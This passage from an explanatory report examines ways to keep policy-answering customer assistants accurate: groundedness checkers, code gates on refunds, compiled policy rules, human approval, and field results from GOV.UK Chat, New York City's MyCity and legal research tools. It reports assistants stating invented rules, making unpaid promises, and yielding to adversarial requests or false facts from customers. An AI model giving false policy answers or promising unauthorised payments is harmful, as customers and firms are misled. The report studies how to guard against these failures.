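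The check first splits the sentence into three claims. In RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' checker described in the section on citations, a language model does this without seeing the passages, so that they can't influence how it words the claims. The model must keep qualifiers such as "only" and "up to", because dropping one changes the claim's meaning.

The check then compares each claim with the passages. The policy contradicts the first claim, supports the second and doesn't mention postage, so RT4CHART labels them "contradicted", "entailed" and "baseless". It also shows the sentences that justify the first two labels. It first compares the claims with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences, because a model reading everything at once can miss a small contradiction. It then compares them with the full text, because the support for a claim may be spread over several blocks, or a later sentence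 may change the meaning of an earlier one.

RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, scores an answer by dividing the number of supported claims by the total (*GSAR*, 2026), so the example scores 1 out of 3. This kind of score is too lenient for long answers. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented refund scores 0.9 and would pass a threshold of 0.8. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if a single claim fails, which suits policy questions better.

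Finally, the software acts on the result. It can block the answer, rewrite it, or pass the customer to a member of staff.

*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) found that small specialized models could match GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting groundedness while running orders of magnitude faster. In a newer approach, a second language model processes the passages, question and answer without writing anything, and a simple statistical classifier uses that model's internal values to predict whether the answer is grounded. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested this with four such models and found that it worked better than asking the same model for its verdict, by at least 0.166 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the classifier doesn't need access to the model that wrote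 the answer, a firm can use it with a rented commercial model.

### How accurate the checks are

Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with two detectors, the open-source LettuceDetect and a commercial one from Vectara. They used two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, the test set whose original labels had missed many errors.

| Check | Faulty answers caught, 408-answer set | Flags that were right | Faulty answers caught, 2,675-answer set | Flags that were right |
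|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 71.8% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Vectara | 26.9% | 100% | 60.8% | 89.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 23.3% | 92.1% | 54.5% | 90.7% |

RT4CHART caught far more errors, at a cost of about one cent per answer. Its developers produced these results and relabelled the larger set themselves. They ran Vectara's detector at its recommended threshold, and a stricter setting would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Much of the advantage seems to come from using a language model as the judge. On the smaller set, GPT-4o mini caught 63.0% of faulty answers with a single prompt, and 86.1% of its flags were right. The choice of judge also matters. When GLM-4.7 replaced GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART caught 99.2% of faulty answers in the larger set, but only 66.3% of its flags were right.

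RT4CHART has two known weaknesses that matter for policies. It can miss a change in certainty, such as "staff may approve a refund" becoming "staff will approve a refund". It also tends to flag good answers when the passages conflict, which is common in an untidy document library.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors without promoting one of their own. Most of the team works at Amazon, which sells a groundedness check, but the comparison didn't include it. On errors that models had made naturally, every detector had an F1 score (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct) below 0.7. One detector scored 0.996 on errors that an earlier team had prompted a model to make, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on natural ones. Accuracy figures from tests with planted errors may therefore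 overstate how well a detector would catch the natural errors in a firm's assistant.

On the researchers' new test set, a plain judge prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It caught 82.1% of unfaithful answers, 60.1% of its flags were right, and 74.9% of its verdicts were correct overall. These figures imply that out of every 1,000 answers, about 347 were unfaithful and the judge caught 285 of them. It also wrongly flagged 189 of the 653 faithful answers, or 29%. Newer judges may do better.

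Every detector did worse on long passages. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and most of the other detectors fell to about 0.5. A policy assistant can easily receive more than 5,000 characters, so a firm should test a detector on prompts of realistic length.

### Checks that cloud providers sell

Amazon and Microsoft offer groundedness checks in their cloud services. Amazon's check needs a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. Its Classic tier doesn't support conversations, so a firm with a chatbot needs the Standard tier. The check scores each answer from 0 to 1 for grounding and for relevance to the question, and blocks the answer if either score is below the threshold the firm has set. AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing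 financial applications and warns that raising it blocks more responses.

Microsoft's check can also correct the answer. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an assistant gives the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, but the source gives v2.2, so the service changes the answer to v2.2. The service supports only English. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft said when it announced the feature that correction brings text closer to the source documents but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

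A buyer can't tell from a threshold of 0.8 what share of errors the check will catch or how many good answers it will block. Providers measure the accuracy figures in their marketing themselves, on documents they chose. A firm can get a better estimate by having staff label several hundred of its assistant's answers, running the check on them at several thresholds, and counting the errors it misses and the good answers it blocks.

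### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good check raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a shop's assistant writes 10,000 answers, of which 2% are unfaithful. The check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Unfaithful answers | Faithful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

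Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about 25%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is unfaithful and the check flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the faithful ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

On a test set where 35% of answers were unfaithful, about 90% of the same check's flags would be right. A firm can't apply the "flags that were right" columns in published comparisons to its own assistant, because that assistant should make errors less often than the models tested. With the error rates that Chen and colleagues' results imply for the Claude judge, the shop would catch 164 unfaithful answers and wrongly flag about 2,800 faithful ones.

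Whether the check is worth using depends on what happens to flagged answers. If the shop blocks all 650, the share of unfaithful answers that reach customers falls from 2% to 0.4%, but 490 customers lose a good answer. If staff review the flagged answers instead, they see about three good answers for every bad one. That review may be reasonable for expensive refunds but wasteful for questions about opening hours.

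A second check can reduce false alarms. The shop could run a small, fast model on every answer and a slower judge only on the 650 it flags. If the judge confirms 90% of the real errors and clears 80% of the false alarms, staff receive 144 unfaithful answers and 98 faithful ones, but the judge misses 16 errors that the first model caught. The benefit would be smaller if the two checks tended to make the same mistakes.

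### Deleting or rewriting flagged claims

Software can repair an answer instead of blocking it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A verifier model scored each of the 7,926 claims in those answers. The researchers compared deleting the failed claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. The software rejected any replacement with a number, date or name that wasn't in the source, and ran the verifier again before accepting a replacement.

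One answer included the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement sometimes went badly, as when the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's pleasant ambiance with a sentence from the source about its overwhelming menu.

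Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%, but rewriting left more unsupported content according to all three judge models. The size of the effect varied widely between judges. With a Qwen model as judge, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 94% to 54% after deletion and to 65% after rewriting. With a Gemma model, it fell from 99% to 95% after deletion and to 98% after rewriting. No people rated the repaired answers, so the study can't show which kind readers would find more useful.

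False alarms do more harm when software acts on them automatically. The verifier flagged 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but annotators had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors, since the original RAGTruth labels are incomplete. Still, the software edited 83.5% of the flagged answers in which annotators had marked no unsupported claims.

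Deleting a true statement from an answer about a returns policy can make the answer misleading. Suppose the assistant writes that sale items qualify only for store credit unless they are faulty, and the verifier wrongly rejects the part about faults. After deletion, a customer with a broken zip is told that sale items qualify only for store credit. Deletion also raises an answer's groundedness score almost automatically, because fewer claims remain that can fail. When a flagged claim is about a condition or an exception, sending the whole answer to staff is safer than removing part of it.

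### Errors that no groundedness check detects

A groundedness check compares an answer only with the supplied passages, so it misses outdated pages, omitted exceptions and rules that don't apply to the customer. If a page is outdated, automatic correction could even make a correct answer wrong. For example, if the search returned only the shop's old page, which gives a period of 30 days, and the model somehow gave the correct period of 14, the software would change the answer to 30.

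A check needs the order record as well as the policy to test whether a rule applies to the customer. Some products also test answers against rules written in formal logic. Both methods work only if the assistant has the right facts about the purchase, and a customer who asks a general question may not have given any.

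## Trials of rules enforced by code and by human approval

A groundedness check judges what an assistant has written, but some assistants can also pay refunds or cancel orders. A firm can take those decisions away from the language model. For refunds, it puts a gate in front of the tool, using ordinary program code to block any payment that fails a written condition, even if the model has misread the policy. The model still talks to the customer and can request a refund. *COMPASS*, a test of organizations' own rules in eight industries, gives one reason to use such a gate. Seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests for things the rules prohibited.

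### One refund rule in three forms

The coat shop's policy, as written in prose, is to accept returns within 14 days and give only store credit for sale items, but to refund the price of any item once staff confirm a fault.

To write this as a logical condition, let $d$ be the number of days since the purchase, let $S$ mean that the item was in a sale, and let $F$ mean that staff have confirmed a fault. Then

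$$\text{cash refund allowed}\iff F\ \lor\ (d\le 14\ \land\ \lnot S)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". As code that runs before the refund tool, the rule might look like this:

```python
def check_refund(order, item, amount, today):
    if amount + item.already_refunded > item.price_paid:
        return "BLOCK: more than the customer paid"
    if item.fault_confirmed_by_staff:
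        return "ALLOW"
    days = (today - order.purchase_date).days
    if days <= 14 and not item.bought_in_sale:
        return "ALLOW"
    return "BLOCK: no cash refund; offer an inspection if the item may be faulty"
```

The code blocks a refund for the sale coat on day 20 and returns the reason, so the assistant can offer an inspection. If staff then record a broken zip, the same request goes through. The dates and the fault come from the shop's records, so a customer can't change the outcome by insisting that a manager has agreed.

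Writing the code also forces the shop to settle points that the written policy leaves open, such as whether the 14 days run from purchase or from delivery and whether several partial refunds can add up to more than the customer paid.

### Gates written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The simulated airline's software will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it. When an agent built on GPT-4o mini failed a task, 78% of the time the final records were wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

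The researchers added four short programs that checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the allowance, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had looked up a record before changing it. The success rate over 250 attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with 750 attempts. The agent completed 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that run.

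They also checked every blocked action against the benchmark's model solution and counted a block as wrong if the solution included the same change. The table includes a fifth gate, on basic economy fares, that they left out of the main trial.

| Gate | Actions blocked | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 0 |
| Look up a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
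| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of all blocks were wrong, including nearly all of the baggage gate's. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. Removing even the passenger gate, which never blocked a correct action, raised success. Chance may explain some of this, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

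Gates did not improve success on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the shop's own tools already reject most forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. Chance could explain the drop, though a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected requests. Finding out what its order system already rejects would therefore help a firm avoid writing redundant checks.

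### Gates compiled from the policy

Writing gates by hand takes a programmer who understands the policy. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had language models do most of this work in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. One model matches each clause of the policy to the tools it restricts and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Another turns the examples into software tests, then writes the gate's code and revises it until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. Staff can review the matched clauses and the code. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a product feature built on this method.

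GPT-4o was the best model at matching clauses. It found 77% of the passages that a careful human reader had linked to the tools, but did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. The researchers also wrote 61 tests for the finished guards. Averaged across the tools, GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% of these tests when people had matched the clauses and 75% when GPT-4o had matched them.

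The guards were tested on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They raised success on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks completed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Prompting the model to reconsider the policy before each action raised the ten-attempt figure only to 27.3%. But a guard that blocked far too much could also score well on these tasks.

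In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) later ran Zwerdling and colleagues' published guards on all 50 airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The guards raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the right outcome was to prevent a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the customer was entitled to a change. Kang's team was promoting a rival method, but the result fits Zwerdling and colleagues' finding that their guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. At a shop, this would mean refusing refunds to customers who qualify.

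### How prose becomes a faulty rule

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) studied the errors that arise when policies are translated into rules. A small open model, Gemma 26B, read the airline and retail policies five times each and proposed rules from a fixed list of conditions prepared by a person. Simple checks then compared each proposed rule with the list of available tools.

One retail clause requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. Other rules required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight, or depended on information that the tool never receives. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate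 run without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also pass every automatic check and still contradict the policy. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful cases.

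The surviving rules greatly reduced violations. The researchers measured these with a separate set of rules that they had written by hand.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the encoded rules | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed, single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

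The airline agent made a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks, because most of the changes it stopped making had been violations. The small fall in retail could be due to chance. Each decision took about three millionths of a second and cost nothing. When the researchers had a second language model check each change instead, task success was about the same, but conversations took 74% longer.

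The gates still let violations through because some clauses had no corresponding rule. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover. The gates also blocked some permitted changes. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" was turned into a rule that blocked the whole tool for changing flights, which agents also use for cabin upgrades that the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found it by having another model review the blocked changes and then checking that model's objections against the records.

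### Guiding the whole conversation

A gate checks only the action an agent is about to take. When a phone customer loses service, a telecom agent may have to ask the customer to check the phone, change a setting and test the connection. The customer does all of this on their own device, so there may be no action for a gate to block. Kang and colleagues counted the requirements in three benchmark policies and found that 27 of the 50 in the telecom policy depend on doing steps in the right order, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy and 1 of 28 in the shop policy.

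PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flowchart in advance. Before each reply to the customer, a second model reads the conversation, works out how far each request has got, and gives the agent the next step. The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four attempts. The middle column is for *PolicyGuard* (2026), the same team's earlier method, in which a second model checks each change only when the agent tries to make it.

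| Tasks | Agent alone | Each change checked | PolicyGuide | Added cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | $0.40 |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | $0.34 |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | $0.56 |

PolicyGuide's gain was large where the order of steps matters and negligible in retail. It also made conversations between five and six times as long, with the average retail task going from about 35 seconds to 194. A shop with simple return rules would get very little benefit from the added time.

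The agent did worse when it had to follow the flowchart without the second model. On a set of 40 retail tasks, the share it completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0%.

PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee compliance. It blocks an unauthorized change once and explains what is missing, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. A firm that uses it for refunds would still need a separate check that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

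### Checking text against formal rules

The same logic can test an assistant's statement. If staff have not yet inspected the sale coat on day 20, the refund condition reduces to $F$, whether staff have confirmed a fault. "You qualify for a cash refund if staff confirm a fault" follows from the rules. "You can have a cash refund even though nothing is wrong with the coat" contradicts them. "You can have a cash refund" neither follows from the rules nor contradicts them, because nobody has established yet whether the coat is faulty, so the assistant should offer an inspection instead of sending that statement. Amazon sells this kind of check for assistants' answers under the name Automated Reasoning checks.

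*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested the approach on contracts, using 95 guidelines for confidentiality agreements from a company's legal playbook. (This Fujitsu system is unrelated to the Kang team's method of the same name.) One example rule flags a contract that allows more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. The system turns each guideline into a logical formula and a set of true-or-false questions. A language model answers the questions from the contract, and a logic program called a solver applies the formula to the answers.

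The researchers compared the system's 475 decisions on five real contracts with those of the company's legal team. The system's F1 score on violations was 73.7 out of 100. GPT-4.1, the model the system uses, scored 42.2 when it was given only the guideline and the whole contract. Having it first pick out the most relevant paragraphs raised the best score only to 42.5, so the difficulty lay in applying the guideline rather than finding the clause.

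Much of the improvement came from clearer rules. Adding a more precise version of each guideline to the prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% without any formal logic, and the full system reached 93.4%. The logic contributed more to consistency. The full system was right in all ten runs for 92.1% of decisions, compared with 69.1% for the plain prompt.

The advantage may be smaller with stronger models. On 40 of the guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 when given the raw guidelines, while the logic system scored 70.8 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lawyers still had to check the results, and 48% to 84% of the system's flags were right, depending on the contract. The test covered one company's playbook and no customer conversations, in which customers give facts piecemeal and sometimes get them wrong.

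### Facts that exist only in the conversation

Code applies a rule correctly only if it has the right facts, and records are the best source of those facts. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues examined, the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation. The gate read the real time from the booking. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gate, and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

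Other facts aren't recorded anywhere. For example, the airline's policy allows an insured customer to cancel for certain reasons, and only the customer knows the reason. A gate can require the assistant to ask for the reason, but it can't verify the answer.

Software also struggles to establish what a customer has agreed to. Airline policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but doesn't make clear whether one "yes" covers two changes that the agent has just described. Yu and colleagues required a separate "yes" for each change. When they recalculated with one "yes" covering every change the agent had announced, the airline agent's violation rate without a gate fell from 66.3% to 36.8%. Keyword matching is another source of error. *PolicyGuard* criticizes a different system for using it, because keyword lists miss customers who agree in different words.

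A gate can't directly check a word such as "reasonable". If the shop accepts returns "in reasonable condition", it could replace the phrase with a list, such as labels attached and no stains, but the list would exclude some coats that staff would accept. The shop could instead have the gate check only that a named member of staff has inspected the coat and recorded a decision, which leaves the judgement to a person.

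### Why a gate does not stop a promise

Suppose the gate blocks the coat refund, but the assistant has already written, "I've arranged your refund, and you'll have it by Friday." The customer now has a written promise of a refund that the shop hasn't paid. The British shop whose order system refused its chatbot's discount code was in a similar position. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's support bot caused trouble without taking any action that a gate could have blocked. Yu and colleagues state that rules about what an agent may say are outside their system's scope.

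A firm could require the assistant to make every offer by calling an "offer" tool. A gate would check the terms, and the software would show the customer only the approved offer. But models don't always call the tool. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents followed a policy on what to offer a customer before paying a refund. The main remaining failure was that models sometimes described an extension in their reply without calling the tool that records the offer, so a gate on that tool would never have run.

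The firm therefore needs to control the message as well. Software can look up prices and entitlements, insert them into the reply, and reject any reply containing an amount of money, a percentage or a deadline that didn't come from the database. This would probably have stopped the BMW dealership's chatbot from offering the balance of a customer's loan as a purchase price, if the software accepted only approved valuations as prices. It would not catch "don't worry, we'll cover it", which promises money without naming a sum.

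For subjects where a wrong word can have serious consequences, such as bereavement fares, legal rights or medical claims, the firm can write the answer itself. The model identifies the subject, and the software sends the approved text unchanged. This keeps invented rules and dropped exceptions out of the answer, but the model can still choose the wrong text, and the approved text can go out of date. The assistant must not add its own summary, because a sentence such as "so you can claim this after your trip" would reintroduce the same errors. Customers with unusual circumstances will find fixed answers frustrating, so this method suits a short list of subjects with a clear way to reach a person.

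A spending limit restricts how much money can be lost to errors that get through. If the assistant can pay at most $50 per refund and $1,000 per day, a faulty rule can't lead to more than $1,000 in payments before someone can look at it the next morning. The limit has to cover totals, because otherwise an assistant that can't pay $120 could make three $40 payments that each pass the check. *Compositional Policy Violations* includes "Cumulative Sum Violation" among its four types of failure. A payment limit doesn't stop an assistant from promising more than it can pay, so the software should apply the same limit to recorded offers.

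### Human approval

A person can decide on requests above the limit. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists mandatory human confirmation of high-impact changes as a common safeguard. But none of the trials of gates and guides described above included a human approver, so they don't show how often approvers catch wrong requests.

That rate determines where the limit should be. Suppose a share $p$ of refund requests is wrong, reviewers catch a share $s$ of those, and each review costs $h$. Reviewing a refund of amount $a$ saves money on average when

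$$p\,s\,a>h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a>\frac{h}{p\,s}$$

Suppose 2% of refund requests are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of those, and each review costs $3. The shop should then review refunds above about $214. If tired reviewers catch only 30%, the threshold rises to $500, and below that the shop would lose less money by letting the errors through. The formula leaves out delays to honest customers. It also leaves out wrong refusals, which reviewers never see because they check only requested refunds.

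The firm can measure the catch rate by occasionally inserting requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers approve. It should stop those payments before they go out. It should also vary what reviewers see. The assistant's summary may include an approval that nobody with the authority gave, as in the handbook tests, so reviewers should see the order, the clause and the customer's original messages. The code should check who gave the approval, since a name typed into a chat doesn't prove who gave it.

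### Handing the customer to a person

Kang and colleagues traced ten of the 18 failed attempts they examined to the guide sending the customer to a human too soon, which wastes staff time. They traced the other eight to the agent leaving out a transfer it should have made, which leaves the customer with an assistant that can't help.

A transfer is also less useful if the customer has to start again. The person taking over needs the original conversation, the documents the assistant used, any offers it made and the reason for the transfer. Offers matter most, because staff who don't know about an offer may contradict it.

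A legal right to reach a human takes effect in California on 1 January 2027, and New York City has proposed its own rules. Firms should check whether these rules apply to them. The safest design gives users a permanent button for reaching staff, so that access doesn't depend on the model. The button works even when the assistant misunderstands a request for a person or keeps trying to solve the problem itself. Outside staffed hours, it needs to create a case that someone will answer.

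### Rigidity, upkeep and unforeseen cases

The most common complaint about coded rules is that they are rigid, and the trials support it. In one airline conversation, the customer had agreed to a booking, but the agent's first request failed because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the error and tried again. The gate blocked the second request because the customer's "yes" counted only for the first. The agent then blamed "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved. The concern is fair, but the gate could compare the two requests and ask again only if the price, flight or passenger had changed.

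A firm can find many such faults before launch by running each new gate over old conversations without letting it block anything, then having staff review what it would have blocked. This would have exposed the baggage gate that was wrong 40 times out of 42. Rules that rarely apply will have few old cases to test, so someone has to write examples for them, including some in which the customer only just qualifies.

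Strong checks also don't have to apply to every request. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) sent only complicated requests through a slower process that checks each change before making it. One such request is for an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. Reliability improved on retail tasks with conflicting demands in all three setups, but the effect across all tasks was mixed. Checking selectively makes sense when a second model does the check slowly, but a gate that takes microseconds can run on every request.

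Upkeep is a longer-lasting burden. Once a rule exists both on a web page and in code, the two versions can differ. If the shop extends its return period to 21 days but forgets to update the gate, the assistant will correctly tell customers they qualify and then fail to pay them. The shop can avoid this by storing the number once and having both the page and the gate read it from there. Recompiling a whole policy is cheap. In the airline trial, it took 40 model calls and cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model. Having someone who knows the policy read the new rules and investigate the differences is more expensive.

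No set of rules covers every case. A customer may bring back a coat on day 16 because a flood closed the shop on days 13 to 15. The code as written will reject the return, while a sensible manager would accept it. The code can instead be set up to send such cases to someone who can make an exception, and to record who made it. If the same exception keeps coming up, the shop should change the policy.

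The firm must also decide what happens when a fact is missing or the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues let the action through if a gate crashed, to avoid blocking customers by mistake. That is reasonable for a change of delivery address that the customer can reverse, but a large refund should wait for a person to approve it.

Better models will reduce the gains from gates. Most of these trials used models well behind the current ones, and the best models already pass most of the corrected airline tasks without a gate. When a model attempts fewer violations, a gate has less to block, but it still wrongly turns away customers who qualify. A gate remains worth having where a single wrong payment is expensive and records can show whether the payment is allowed. For a $15 refund, an occasional error by a good model may cost the shop less than maintaining the rule.

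## Measurements of assistants in use

Whether a gate or a groundedness check is worth using depends on how often the assistant is wrong without it. A firm can't learn this from public benchmarks, because their developers choose the questions. Someone has to collect real users' questions, work out the right answers and count the assistant's errors. The British government has done this for GOV.UK Chat, but has published only part of the results.

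### GOV.UK Chat

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first public test, in which the UK's Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to use an early version of its assistant, built on an OpenAI model. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful. Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires, but the agency gave no accuracy figure. A few answers presented false information as fact, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

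Two more pilots followed, a much larger one on the web from November 2024 and a smaller one in the GOV.UK phone app in 2025. The agency then released the assistant to all users of the app.

| | Invited test | Web pilot | App pilot | First seven weeks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 | More than 7,800 |
| Questions | Not stated | 23,838 | 2,670 | More than 15,000 |
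| Answers reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 | Not stated |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 | Not stated |

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The agency attributes the rise to its data scientists' work and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question, so the share containing a false statement is probably below 10%, but the agency doesn't publish that figure.

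It also doesn't state which sample produced the 90%. If it was the 1,338 answers from the app pilot, the margin of sampling error would be only about 1.6 percentage points either way. The grading is a bigger source of doubt, because the agency doesn't report how often its automated tools agreed with its experts.

The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. During the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the agency had the assistant ask them to clarify.

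The assistant became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. If 10,000 of the first 15,000 questions received an answer, 90% accuracy would mean about 1,000 wrong or incomplete answers. That number could grow quickly because the app had 563,000 registered users at launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). As of March, the agency planned to start testing ways to offer the assistant on the GOV.UK website later in the year.

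The 90% figure is hard to judge without knowing how people would do if they didn't have the assistant. The agency says its assistant scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't give their scores. In 2024, the agency told a reader that it had not compared the assistant with ordinary search on the website. Comparing the assistant with call-centre staff answering the same questions would be even more useful, because some users said it saved them a phone call.

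### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, promising information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it on rules they could look up. It told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, though rare exceptions allow some landlords to refuse vouchers.

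The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that a tenants' lawyer later asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and it firmly said no. The reporters then asked the same question twice in the same words, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got, perhaps because the city was already changing the chatbot. By then, the city had added a warning not to treat the answers as professional advice, but when the reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it said yes.

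These tests show how little work it takes to find a serious fault. City staff who knew the rules on tips and cash could have asked the same questions before launch. At a panel that March, the commissioner for small business services had mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." The tests don't give an error rate, because the reporters chose the subjects and published the failures.

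Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" (Engadget, *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024), but the quoted statement includes no accuracy figure. The city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

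Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the reporters' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money.

### Legal research tools

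Legal research tools, like policy assistants, search a controlled collection and cite what they find. Their makers had advertised them as avoiding invented answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools with 202 questions in spring 2024. They publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

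The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

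Ask Practical Law AI seems about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it seldom gave a usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. A firm that reports errors as a share of all questions can make its assistant look better by having it decline more often.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Westlaw's hallucinated answers contained reasoning errors in 61% of cases and involved poor retrieval in 20%, compared with 28% and 47% for Lexis+ AI. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a court decision that had in fact struck the law down.

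People graded every answer. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). With 202 questions, Westlaw's 33% also has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

### The vendors' replies

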